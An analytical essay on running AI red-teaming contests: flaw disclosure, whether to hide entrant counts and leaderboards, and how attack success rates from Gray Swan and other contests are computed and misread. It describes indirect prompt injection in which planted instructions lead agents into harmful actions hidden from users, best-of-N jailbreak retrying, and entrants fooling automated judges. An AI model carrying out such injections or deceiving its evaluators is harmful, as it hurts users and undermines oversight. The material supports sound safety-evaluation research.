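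Several researchers have tried to adapt coordinated disclosure to AI. In the UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the institute and the NCSC examined how far methods from software security could help. They drew partly on the institute's experience of judging Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, according to Professional Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they advised companies to define what counts as a success, deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The two agencies left open how public disclosure programmes should be and how companies should cooperate on attacks that transfer between models.

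*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses the second of these questions. It compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and finds little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. A researcher who finds an attack that works on five companies' models may therefore have to report it five times. The forms range from 7 to 53 questions, and only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

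The researchers built a single form to replace this repeated work, with six required questions and about two dozen optional ones. The reporter chooses the recipients, which can include AI companies, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents, and the system sends them all the same report. The form accepts any kind of flaw, not just security vulnerabilities, as Longpre and others proposed in 2025. The system doesn't store reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone seeking working attacks.

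Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked security researchers to test early versions of their system using real flaws. They don't yet have evidence that it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They let policymakers decide how long a reporter should wait before going public.

Nondisclosure agreements could make the system less useful for the most serious attacks. An entrant in Anthropic's bounty who discovered that a jailbreak also worked on GPT-5.6 would apparently need Anthropic's permission to tell OpenAI.

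## Why hide the number of entrants or the live standings?

The usual argument for hiding the number of entrants or the live standings is about effort. People may try harder, or give up, when they learn how many rivals they have or how far ahead the leader is. Economists have studied this at length, though mostly in contests unrelated to AI safety, and it is unclear whether any safety organiser has reasoned this way.

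### Which headcount?

An organiser can usually choose from several headcounts to publish. The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge, a red teaming contest that ran in March and April 2026, has four: 1,219 joined, 295 active, 320 participants, and 307 contributors to the final dataset of attacks. The last figure comes from Zindi's closing announcement, *Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026).

Zindi doesn't define these terms, and oddly there were more participants than active people. Entrants could compete alone or in registered teams, so perhaps a team counted once as active while each member counted as a participant, but this is a guess. About 25 per cent of those who joined got an attack into the dataset, but the figure is 96 per cent if we count only those Zindi calls participants.

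Apart Research ran a three-day contest in September 2026 in which teams wrote reports on responding to AI incidents. Schipper (2026), one of the judges, gives 971 sign-ups and 234 entries in *Eight reports, one bar*. The percentage of registrants who finished depends on team size. It was 24 per cent if everyone worked alone, and 72 per cent, or about 700 people, if teams averaged three members.

Gray Swan counts about 15,000 members on its Discord. Fredrikson told Kahn that this number hasn't fallen, but that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models because the work has become more technical. People who lose interest in red teaming often don't leave the Discord, so membership can hold steady while the number of active attackers drops. Only 464 people took part in Gray Swan's three-week contest in late 2025.

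### How rivals affect effort

Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which effort buys tickets. Suppose n equally able people compete for a prize of V. Someone who spends x, while the others spend S between them, wins with probability x/(x + S) and so expects to gain

V·x/(x + S) − x

It pays to keep spending until one more dollar of effort adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when V·S/(x + S)² = 1. If everyone is in the same position, S is (n − 1)x, and each person spends

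x = (n − 1)V/n²

With a prize of $10,000, each of two entrants puts in $2,500 worth of effort, while each of ten puts in $900 worth. Each person does less in the bigger contest, but the total effort the organiser gets rises from $5,000 to $9,000.

Hiding the number of entrants won't make ten people work as hard as two, because entrants will make their own estimates. Suppose there are five contests with two entrants for every contest with ten. The five small contests have ten entrants in total, as many as the large one, so an entrant who doesn't know the number is equally likely to be in a small contest or the large one. The best amount to spend is then $1,700, halfway between the best amounts for two entrants ($2,500) and ten ($900).

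| | Two entrants | Ten entrants | Average total per contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser discloses the number | $2,500 each, $5,000 in total | $900 each, $9,000 in total | $5,667 |
| Organiser hides the number | $1,700 each, $3,400 in total | $1,700 each, $17,000 in total | $5,667 |

Hiding the number of entrants makes people work harder in the large contest and less hard in the small ones, and the two effects cancel exactly. Lim and Matros (2009), in *Contests with a stochastic number of players*, studied such contests, where each potential entrant has a fixed chance of taking part. They found that entrants can spend more than the prize is worth, like the ten people who spend $17,000 here. According to Jiao (2011), in *Essays on Contests Design with Stochastic Entry and Information Disclosure*, they also showed that expected total effort is the same whether or not the number of entrants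 is disclosed.

Jiao shows that this result depends on how effort turns into tickets. In the lottery above, 1 per cent more effort always yields 1 per cent more tickets. The result still holds if 1 per cent more effort always yields 2 per cent more tickets, or half a per cent more, provided that the contest has an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same effort. It fails if the percentage changes with the level of effort.

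The exact test uses the number of tickets, f(x), that an effort of x buys. Jiao divides f(x) by its slope, f′(x), to get a function H(x):

- If H is a straight line, disclosure has no effect on expected total effort.
- If H curves upwards, hiding the number produces more effort. News of many rivals then discourages people more than news of few rivals encourages them.
- If H curves downwards, disclosing the number produces more effort.

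The gain can be tiny. In one of Jiao's examples of an upward curve, f(x) is the logarithm of 1 + x, and hiding the number in the two-or-ten example would raise total effort, measured as a share of the prize, by only about 1 per cent. Jiao also finds that when H curves consistently in one direction, announcing a range such as "100 to 500 entrants" is never the best choice.

*Information Disclosure in Contests with Endogenous Entry* reports a laboratory experiment in which people first chose between entering a contest and taking an alternative. Theory predicted that disclosing the number of entrants would not affect total investment. Disclosure had no effect when the alternative was poor, but it strongly raised total investment when the alternative was good, because people who knew they had few rivals overspent. Skilled red teamers can often earn money from bug bounties or ordinary security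 work, so a safety contest may be closer to the case with a good alternative. If so, an organiser that wants more effort should publish the number of entrants.

An organiser may also find it hard to keep a promise to hide the number of entrants. Lim and Matros found that an organiser who can decide after seeing the number always reveals it. If at least two people have entered, learning that the number is low makes each of them try harder, so an organiser with few entrants wants to announce it during the contest. Entrants then take silence as a sign of a large field, which gives an organiser with a medium-sized field a reason to announce the number too, and the same reasoning extends to larger fields.

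### Total effort or one brilliant attack

A company that runs a red teaming competition to test a new safeguard may care more about whether anyone can break the safeguard than about the entrants' total effort.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms. Adding rivals reduced everyone's effort and worsened their results, but it also raised the chance that at least one person would find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more on problems with a well-known method, while a larger field produced a better winning result on problems where nobody knew in advance which approach would work.

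More entrants can raise the chance that someone succeeds, even if each one works less hard. For example, if two people work hard and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. If ten people work less hard and each has a 2 per cent chance, it is about 18 per cent. Finding a universal jailbreak is probably one of the uncertain problems, since people have done it in many different ways.

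This is a good argument for letting many people in, but it doesn't settle whether to tell them how many there are. Chen finds in *Disclosure policies in research contests with stochastic entry* that hiding the number can raise the expected winning bid even where it leaves the expected total unchanged. Whether it does depends on how many people might enter, how likely each is to take part and how much the prize is worth to them, all of which an organiser would have to guess.

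### Does a live leaderboard spur people on?

A live leaderboard can encourage or discourage someone who is behind, depending on the leader's score. If that score is low, another evening's work might be enough to take first place, but if it is very high, the sensible choice may be to stop.

*Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (Aoyagi, 2010) models a two-stage contest between two people whose scores depend on both effort and luck. The organiser decides in advance what to tell them about the gap in their scores after the first stage. If luck follows the usual bell curve, both work harder in the second stage when the race is close and relax when it is one-sided. The best policy depends on how quickly extra effort becomes harder to make.

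Suppose close and one-sided races are equally likely. One more hour of work adds $9 to a person's expected winnings in a close race and $1 in a one-sided race, so it is worth $5 on average to someone who can't see the standings. People keep working until the next hour costs more than it is worth:

| Cost of the next hour after h hours | Hours in a close race | Hours in a one-sided race | Average with standings shown | Hours with standings hidden |
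|---|---|---|---|---|
| h dollars | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| h² dollars | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| √h dollars | 81 | 1 | 41 | 25 |

Hiding the standings gets more work out of entrants when the burden of each further hour rises at an increasing rate, as in the middle row. This may describe entrants who have jobs and are running out of free evenings. But Aoyagi notes that economists don't generally agree on which pattern is typical, so an organiser would need data to decide whether to hide the standings.

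The best data from real contests support showing the standings. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied 57 Kaggle contests with prizes from $1,000 to $500,000. All 57 had a live leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall used a model to estimate its effect. They modelled entrants as repeatedly deciding whether another submission was worth making, fitted the model to the data, and simulated the same contests with entrants seeing only their own scores. They estimate that the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21 per cent and the top score by 1.7 per cent on average, mainly because strong entrants submitted more. They also estimate that it lowered the top score in about a fifth of the contests.

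The benefit was larger where a submission was expensive relative to the prize, and where strong entrants' scores varied widely. When scores vary widely, the lead changes often, so a person who is behind has more reason to continue.

Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment with 220 students at the University of Illinois, randomly assigned to 44 five-person contests. The students had ten days to solve a prediction problem, and the winner of each contest got a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, and those without one received about 8. The gap was far larger than in the simulations, but students without a leaderboard got no feedback, not even their own scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing rivals' scores from the effect of seeing one's own progress.

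*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) did separate them, and found the opposite result. In its laboratory contests, 96 students competed in pairs. Each had ten chances to pay $1 for a randomly drawn score, and the highest score won $10. Pairs bought 8.50 draws on average when each person saw only their own score, and 7.54 when they also saw the leading score. The winning score was also higher without the leaderboard.

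The length of the contests may explain the conflict. In the model that Hudja and colleagues tested, a leaderboard reduces effort in a short contest, because a person who falls behind has little time to catch up, but increases effort in a long enough one. By that reasoning, a leaderboard is more likely to discourage entrants in a three-hour event like IMDA's in January 2026 than in a Gray Swan contest lasting several weeks. IMDA's scoring also favoured whoever solved a challenge first, which made catching up even harder.

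A third experiment found no clear effect. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025), pairs of people bid for a prize over two rounds, and both paid their bids whether they won or lost. Between rounds, they learned either their rival's exact bid, only who was ahead, or only whether the rival's bid had reached a certain level. Total bids didn't differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback. But everyone got some feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an organiser hides the standings completely.

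As a compromise, an organiser can give no feedback early on and then announce each success as soon as it happens. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) calculate in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* that this gets the most effort in their model. In the model, early successes earn a better chance of the prize, and people work continuously through the period without feedback.

None of these studies involved red teaming, where prizes are often arranged differently. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest had weekly prizes as well as overall ones, so someone too far behind to win overall could still win money the following week. A runaway leader should therefore discourage other entrants less. But regular entrants may recognise the user names at the top. Jiao finds that hiding entrants' abilities from one another raises total effort, at least when each extra unit of effort is as hard as the last, so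 a familiar name could put people off before its owner has scored many points.

A live table of target systems has a separate problem, because entrants could use it to find the weakest model and concentrate on that. That would undo some of the benefit of shuffling the code names, as Dziemian and colleagues did. (Live scores can also leak the answers to a hidden test set, which is a reason to hide them even if they do motivate people.)

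Sometimes an organiser has no reliable standings to show. Zindi revealed the final scores of the African challenge 40 days after it closed. Several AI judges had to mark each valid attack out of 20, and the organisers then checked whether the attacks worked again under controlled conditions. A table published during the contest could only have been a rough guide to the final ranking.

### What entrants want

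The lottery formula includes no motive except the prize. With 464 equal entrants, it predicts that each will put in about $21.50 worth of effort for every $10,000 in prizes. The 464 people in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest made almost 600 attempts each on average, so many of them probably wanted more than the money. Lemus and Marshall likewise suspect that many low-scoring Kaggle entrants aren't really trying to win. They also cite earlier research on people who contribute good work to show employers their skills, or who compete for status.

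People with these motives are worse off when an organiser hides the final ranking. Kahn reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. Someone with that background may have no better evidence of technical skill than a public ranking. Gray Swan now offers training certificates and invites top performers to work on real testing projects. A certificate is useful to a beginner, but it doesn't show that its holder beat hundreds of other people.

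Other entrants may not want to be listed publicly. A lawyer might not want clients to find their name on a page about breaking AI safeguards, and a security professional might not want an employer to see that they ranked 250th. Pseudonyms solve most of this problem, because only entrants who did well need to tell an employer which user name is theirs.

A low score can also be unfair, especially when people do the judging. Schipper marked eight reports for Apart on a scale from 1 to 5, then checked the marks for drift. The average presentation mark had risen from 2.50 for the first four reports to 3.25 for the last four. The later reports might have been better, but after rereading the first four, Schipper decided that two of the marks had been too harsh. Most judges probably don't check for drift, so a team could be near the bottom of a published table partly because a judge read its report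 among the first.

The risk of embarrassing weak teams is a reason to leave low-ranked names out of the table, as the Concordia organisers did, but not to hide the whole ranking. Apart asks its judges to write a critique for every team, so even a team that does badly can learn something without being embarrassed in public.

### Hiding a low turnout

An organiser may also hide the number of entrants because a low turnout would be embarrassing. A sponsor that paid for a large public test won't be pleased if only 30 people enter, and a journalist may lose interest. For the contests discussed here, this motive is only a guess. For example, nothing suggests that turnout was poor in the 2026 Gray Swan rounds that Reflection AI lists without entrant numbers.

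Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan's community would "definitely" be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it engaged. An organiser determined to hide a lack of interest would be unlikely to admit that, although Fredrikson was talking about the whole community, not the entrants in any one contest.

An organiser with a poor turnout can also publish its largest headcount without defining it, which is easier than staying silent. For the African challenge, Zindi published both "1,219 joined" and "295 active". Giving only the first figure would have been true, but it would have made turnout look about four times as large. When an organiser gives only one large number and doesn't say what it counts, readers should be about as cautious as if it gave none.

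### What changes when the contest closes

The argument that secrecy increases effort no longer applies once submissions close, because entrants can't do any more work. It may still apply weakly if the organiser repeats the contest, because entrants can use last year's count to estimate how many rivals they will have. Jiao suggests that an organiser that runs repeated contests might keep every count secret to protect its reputation for secrecy. But an organiser that needs to attract strangers usually wants to advertise a high turnout, and the theory gives little reason to think that secrecy would increase effort much.

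Entrants' concerns last much longer. A results page can stay online for years, and an employer may find it when someone who came 250th as a student is looking for a job. A winner may want the page to stay online because the result can still help their career. Both concerns are about names and ranks. The number of entrants identifies nobody, so entrants' privacy is no reason to hide it.

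## Can scores from different competitions be compared?

An organiser might also withhold a ranking because readers would misread it. Someone who sees one model at 3 per cent and another at 12 may conclude that the first is four times as hard to break, even if the contests counted different things. None of the AI safety organisers discussed so far has given this as their reason. But a long-running conference on search engines has restricted comparisons partly for this reason, and red teaming results are easy to misread.

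### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates often can't support the conclusions people draw from them. They compare the problem to a medical trial in which 65 per cent of patients survive on a new drug and 40 per cent on the old one, but survival is measured after two years for the new drug and after three for the old. Those figures can't show which drug is better, however many patients took part.

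In the same way, a success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. Which probability it estimates depends on the threat model, a description of what the attackers want, what they are allowed to do and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Survival after two years and survival after three are not.
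- **Measurement validity:** each rate must be a good estimate of the probability it is supposed to measure.

One example is a published comparison of two ways of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2, in which one method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests and the other on 31 per cent. The higher-scoring method generated 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while the other method generated a single response. If a request works only 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better.

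Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker could succeed just by repeating a request. They took 160 requests from a study that had compared 17 jailbreaks, most of them with about 50 tries per request. In that study, plain requests with no jailbreak, tried once each, worked 31 per cent of the time on a small version of Llama 2, and the best jailbreak reached 88 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up. For 83 per cent of the requests, their judge rated at least one reply a success. They used a different judge from the original study, so the gap between 83 and 88 per cent is uncertain, but many of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60 per cent.

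Entrants in a red teaming contest can also retry as often as they like, so the share of tasks that somebody eventually completes depends heavily on how many attempts people make.

### How judges can change a ranking

Even if two contests count the same thing, their judges may make different mistakes. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. If a judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of the failures, then on average

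reported rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against two models exactly half the time and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each model's replies, yet the reported success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. On the first model, the judge recognises 76 per cent of successes and accepts 16 per cent of failures, so it undercounts successes overall. On the second, it recognises 90 per cent of successes and accepts 30 per cent of failures, so it overcounts them.

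False successes matter most when real ones are rare. If 0.5 per cent of attacks on a model succeed, a judge that recognises 90 per cent of successes and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of failures will give a success rate of about 1.4 per cent, nearly three times the true rate.

Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

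The tasks can also be invalid. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, and few people would call answering it a safety failure. Of the ten requests about politics, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules. A model that answered all ten would score very badly even though most of its answers were acceptable.

### Four success rates from the spring 2025 contest

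Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest shows how many different rates one event can produce:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.46 per cent | Successes as a share of all attempts |
| 12.7 per cent | "All" attacks, with no explanation of the calculation |
| 100 per cent | Tasks on which every model failed at least once |
| 20 to 60 per cent | Tasks on which a model failed after one try with a selected attack |

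The 3.46 per cent comes from the results that Gray Swan published in May 2025, which give the number of successes and attempts for each of the 22 models. They add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 attempts. (The rounded totals of 62,000 and 1.8 million give 3.4 per cent.)

The 12.7 per cent figure comes from a table of average success rates in the research paper *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The same table gives 5.7 per cent for direct attacks, in which the entrant talks to the agent, and 27.1 per cent for indirect attacks, in which the entrant hides instructions in something the agent reads. The researchers define the success rate as successful interactions divided by "the total number of user sessions per model". If a session is one attempt, the overall figure should be about 3.46 per cent. The 12.7 per cent also cannot be an average of the models' rates in the May results,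 because the highest of those rates is 6.49 per cent.

The researchers may have divided by submissions instead. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, 3.2 per cent of attempts and 12.8 per cent of submissions succeeded, almost the same pair of numbers. If the researchers did divide by submissions, the spring contest had about 490,000 of them.

Or they may have averaged the rates for individual tasks. Suppose entrants make 1,000 attempts on an easy task and succeed 300 times (30 per cent), then make 9,000 attempts on a hard one and succeed 90 times (1 per cent). Their overall rate is 390 out of 10,000, or 3.9 per cent, but the average of the two tasks' rates is 15.5 per cent. People make more attempts on hard tasks, so this kind of average can be much higher than the overall rate. The paper doesn't make clear which explanation is correct.

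The 100 per cent figure means that entrants broke every model at least once on each of the 44 tasks. They made an average of more than 1,850 attempts on each of the 968 combinations of model and task. With that many attempts, even a model that failed only once in 400 would have about a 99 per cent chance of failing at least once. The figure is good evidence that none of the models was secure against a large crowd, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

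Some individuals may have come close to 100 per cent on their own. The top five entrants were each credited with 924 successes, which is exactly 44 tasks on 21 models (or 42 tasks on all 22). This was probably the maximum possible score, which would explain the tie.

The researchers also use "100% attack success rate" for the benchmark they built from the contest's best attacks. One selected attack per task made models fail on 20 to 60 per cent of tasks, and most models failed on nearly all tasks after 10 to 100 tries. The phrase therefore doesn't mean that every attack worked every time.

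All these figures depend on judges that entrants could sometimes fool. One task was to make an agent speak French, which its instructions prohibited. An entrant asked it to repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the judge accepted the result as French. Another task was to make an agent knowingly sell insulin at an illegal price. An entrant convinced the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so that ten times the price seemed fair, and the judge accepted that too.

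The researchers found these cases by checking some submissions by hand, and they didn't estimate how common such mistakes were. The appeals process couldn't correct these mistakes because nobody had a reason to appeal an undeserved success.

### The late-2025 contest

Dziemian and colleagues explain their totals much better. The agent used software tools in 18 of their contest's 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in 8. Entrants planted instructions for the agent to read and usually had to hide the resulting harm from the user.

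Entrants made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2 per cent of attempts or 12.8 per cent of submissions. Entrants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit, so the submissions are mostly attacks that looked promising. The rate per submission measures how often the judges agreed with an entrant who thought an attack had worked.

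The rate per attempt is closer to what most readers want to know, but it includes unsubmitted attempts as failures, although no judge looked at them. If entrants didn't submit some attacks that had worked, the true rate is higher than 3.2 per cent.

Dziemian and colleagues left the results of an early round with four scenarios out of their final reporting, so their rates for individual models cover 37 scenarios. But in their abstract, they attribute the 8,648 successes to all 41. They also report more than 240,000 attempts in one place and about 272,000 in another, without explaining the difference.

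Attack success rates for individual models range from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues caution that effort was uneven because entrants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. They also note that entrants could see the whole conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. They therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against treating them as measures of security in real use.

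They also have reasons to trust the ranking. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, there was no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, and the order of the models stayed largely stable during the contest.

A rough calculation suggests how far the ranking can be trusted. If every attempt were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent for Opus, with 12,000 attempts, and 8.1 to 8.9 for Gemini, with 19,600. But attempts by the same person tend to be alike, and the researchers' filter removed only exact copies. If each person makes m attempts on a model, and the results of those attempts have a correlation of ρ, the interval becomes wider by a factor of

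√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 150 people attacked each model equally often and ρ were 0.05, a value invented for illustration, the intervals for Opus and Gemini would still be far apart, at about 0.2 to 0.8 per cent and 7.4 to 9.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.0 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.3. Under the same assumptions, with 20,000 attempts each, about average for the contest, their intervals would overlap, at 0.6 to 1.4 and 0.9 to 1.7. A buyer could be confident that Opus was harder to break than Gemini, but not that Sonnet was harder to break than Haiku.

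Wider intervals also can't correct for differences in test conditions. Three models couldn't process images, so they skipped the scenarios that involved operating a computer through its screen, where Gemini did worst. Dziemian and colleagues calculate that Gemini would still have come last without those scenarios, but by a much smaller margin. They turned off step-by-step reasoning for most models but not for Gemini, Haiku or Kimi K2. GPT-5.1 joined only for the last round. They also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect some models, so customers might get a safer product than the one tested.

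The order of the models also depends on the measure. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, Qwen3 VL was the easiest to break, with 53 per cent of the attacks succeeding, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini. Opus was the hardest to break on both measures, with 2.5 per cent of the rerun attacks succeeding.

### Did models become safer during 2025?

Whether the two contests show that models became harder to break depends on which rates the reader compares. Successes per attempt were 3.46 per cent in spring and 3.2 per cent later in the year, which suggests that little changed. Comparing the spring paper's 12.7 per cent with the later 3.2 per cent would suggest that models had become four times as hard to break, while comparing the spring 3.46 per cent with the later 12.8 per cent would suggest that they had become much easier to break.

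Even the two rates per attempt aren't really comparable:

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Length of attack | One or more messages | One planted text |
| Did the attack have to stay hidden? | No | In most scenarios |
| Successes per attempt | 3.46 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| Range across models | 1.47 to 6.49 per cent | 0.5 to 8.5 per cent |

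Some of these differences affect the rates in opposite directions. In the spring contest, indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, so a contest with only indirect attacks should have a higher rate. But an attack that must also stay hidden is harder, which should lower the rate. The similar totals are therefore consistent with a large improvement, a decline or no change.

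Both contests also tested models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Comparing either contest's rates with those from Gray Swan's November 2026 contest would raise the same problems.

Rerunning the same attacks on an old and a new model is a better way to measure change. Dziemian and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time against it, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is good evidence of progress against those attacks, although entrants had developed some of them specifically against the older model.

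### Rules against boasting

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since the early 1990s, has dealt with unfair comparisons for decades. Teams from universities and companies test their search systems on the same documents and questions, then meet to discuss the results. Before taking part, each team must sign TREC's *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results*, which sets these rules:

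- No team may use its results in advertisements or send press releases about them to national or international media.
- Marketing literature must be accurate, state which measures it relies on and refer to the full proceedings.
- Teams may not compare themselves with other named teams on individual tests.
- Any comparison between systems needs a test of statistical significance, and the team must report the outcome of that test.
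- Scientific papers must state the limits of the testing conditions.

A team that breaks the rules may lose its place in future conferences.

The agreement gives two reasons for these rules: incomplete or inaccurate claims could damage the reputation of the conference or its participants, and they could discourage people from taking part. The rules are therefore meant to protect participants' reputations as well as to avoid misleading readers. A similar concern about reputation led AI companies to ask for anonymity.

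In its *Statement on Product Testing and Advertising*, TREC explains why the scores could mislead. A company may enter a research prototype instead of the product it sells, and a team may deliberately make one part of its system worse to study another part. The scores are comparable as results on the same task, but they don't necessarily show whose product is better. The DEF CON challenge had the same problem because companies lent a mixture of systems.

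TREC restricts what participants can claim but doesn't keep the results secret. According to the guide *TREC Lingo*, TREC ranks the submissions but has no official winners. It releases the data and results after a delay that gives participants time to publish their own papers. Other researchers can then get the test questions, the correct answers and each system's output by signing a data-sharing agreement.

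This openness seems to have been useful. In *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*, Voorhees reports that search systems became twice as effective in TREC's first six years, and she mainly credits the shared test collections. She works on TREC at NIST, so she isn't neutral, but her explanation is a reason to publish data even when advertising is restricted.

NIST has been stricter in some of its other evaluations. In its speaker recognition evaluation, which tests software that identifies people by voice, NIST (2021) let teams publish their own results but not compare them with another team's without that team's written consent. Teams could not advertise that they had come first. The charts in NIST's own report left out participants' names. NIST cites a federal regulation against implying that it endorses a product, which explains the ban on advertising, but gives no reason for leaving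 out the names.

NIST's practice varied even within this series. Teams had to enter a related challenge before taking part in the 2021 evaluation, and NIST set up a public results table for that challenge with columns for rank and team.

The current rules for NIST's generative AI challenges still restrict advertising but allow more disclosure. NIST may publish rankings with participants' names. Participants may discuss their own results, but they can't use any ranking, including their own, in promotional material. The ARIA pilot's unexplained ban on performance claims fits this older custom, so it probably had similar reasons.

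Such agreements can't bind people who never signed them. Bill Dimm, writing on a legal technology blog, describes a vendor that had not taken part in TREC's 2009 legal track but compared its software favourably with systems that had, in a test of finding Enron emails about fantasy football. A journalist or a rival company could likewise ignore an AI safety contest's rules without fearing exclusion from the next event.

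### Do caveats work?

People who want to withhold rankings can reply that a caveat only helps if readers see it. Summaries often leave caveats out, and even those by the researchers themselves can do this. The abstract of Dziemian and colleagues' paper gives the range from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent without mentioning uneven effort or dominant entrants. CAISI's summary also omits these caveats when it describes the models as having "differed sharply", though it presents such comparisons as a help to people choosing a model.

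News headlines have even less room for cautions. A headline writer working from the spring 2025 paper could report 100 per cent rather than 3.46 without printing anything false. These are only examples, and it is unclear how often news reports drop such cautions or how much harm this does. CAISI's summary may also have left readers with a roughly correct impression, since the gap between the best and worst models is too large to be noise.

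If the scores were withheld, people would still compare models, but they would use weaker evidence, such as company marketing or the Gray Swan chief executive's interview remarks about Chinese models.

Withholding also removes the information readers need to judge whether two scores are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define success rates ambiguously, and that mistakes are hard to correct later without detailed logs. They had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't enough. Outsiders can tell that the 12.7 per cent figure from the spring 2025 contest is not the rate per attempt only because Gray Swan published successes and attempts for every model. They can check this without knowing the names of the seven code-named models, as long as they have those models' totals.

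Poor comparability is therefore a reason to publish more detail with a score, starting with the totals used to calculate it and a range of uncertainty. An organiser worried about false precision could also put models into broad groups instead of ranking them from 1 to 13. Sonnet and Haiku might then share a group, while Opus and Gemini would clearly belong in different ones. Headline writers could still exaggerate the difference between the groups, but the organiser would not have given them a winner that the data don't support.

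The case for leaving a model out of a ranking is stronger when there is too little data to place it. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 contest late and received 13,958 attempts, while another model received 118,905. Gray Swan ranked o3 sixth, but published both totals and noted the late arrival. Gray Swan could have left o3 unranked and still published its 349 successes for readers to interpret.

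## What can an outsider infer from partial results or silence?

Organisers often release a single figure from a contest, such as the winner's score or the average across all target systems. An outsider can use arithmetic to work out which other scores it rules out, though sometimes it rules out very little. Silence is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on who could have published the results and what they expected readers to think.

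### The winner's score without the number of entrants

Suppose everyone in a contest is equally skilled and their scores differ only by luck, following the normal curve. Somebody still has to come first, and the winner's lead over the average grows with the number of entrants:

| Equally skilled entrants | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average | Chance that somebody is at least 3 standard deviations above average |
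|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1 per cent |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13 per cent |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 74 per cent |

If the average score is 500 and the standard deviation is 50, a winning score of 650 is good evidence of skill in a contest with ten entrants. With 1,000 entrants, we would expect luck alone to produce a slightly higher winning score.

A rough count of entrants is enough to estimate how far above average the best score should be. For the African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge, the expected best score is 3.3 standard deviations above average with the 1,219 people who joined and 2.9 with the 295 who were active, so a fourfold error in the count makes little difference. The lack of an average and a spread is a bigger obstacle. If an organiser publishes only the winning score, outsiders can't tell how many standard deviations above average a score of 650 is.

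The normal curve also describes some contests poorly. The top five entrants in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest tied at what was probably the maximum score, so the winning score mostly reflects that limit. Skill can also be very uneven. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and in four of the five, a single person had written every attack. A winner like that may be far better than luck would suggest, but the winning score is then a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker could do.

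### "Nobody broke it"

Suppose each attempt on a system has a probability p of succeeding, and N independent attempts all fail. The chance of that happening is (1 − p)^N. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

An organiser could say "nobody broke it" after 300 failed attempts or after 30,000. After 300, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, and at that rate an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. After 30,000, the rate could be at most about 0.01 per cent, and at that rate the same attacker has about a 10 per cent chance.

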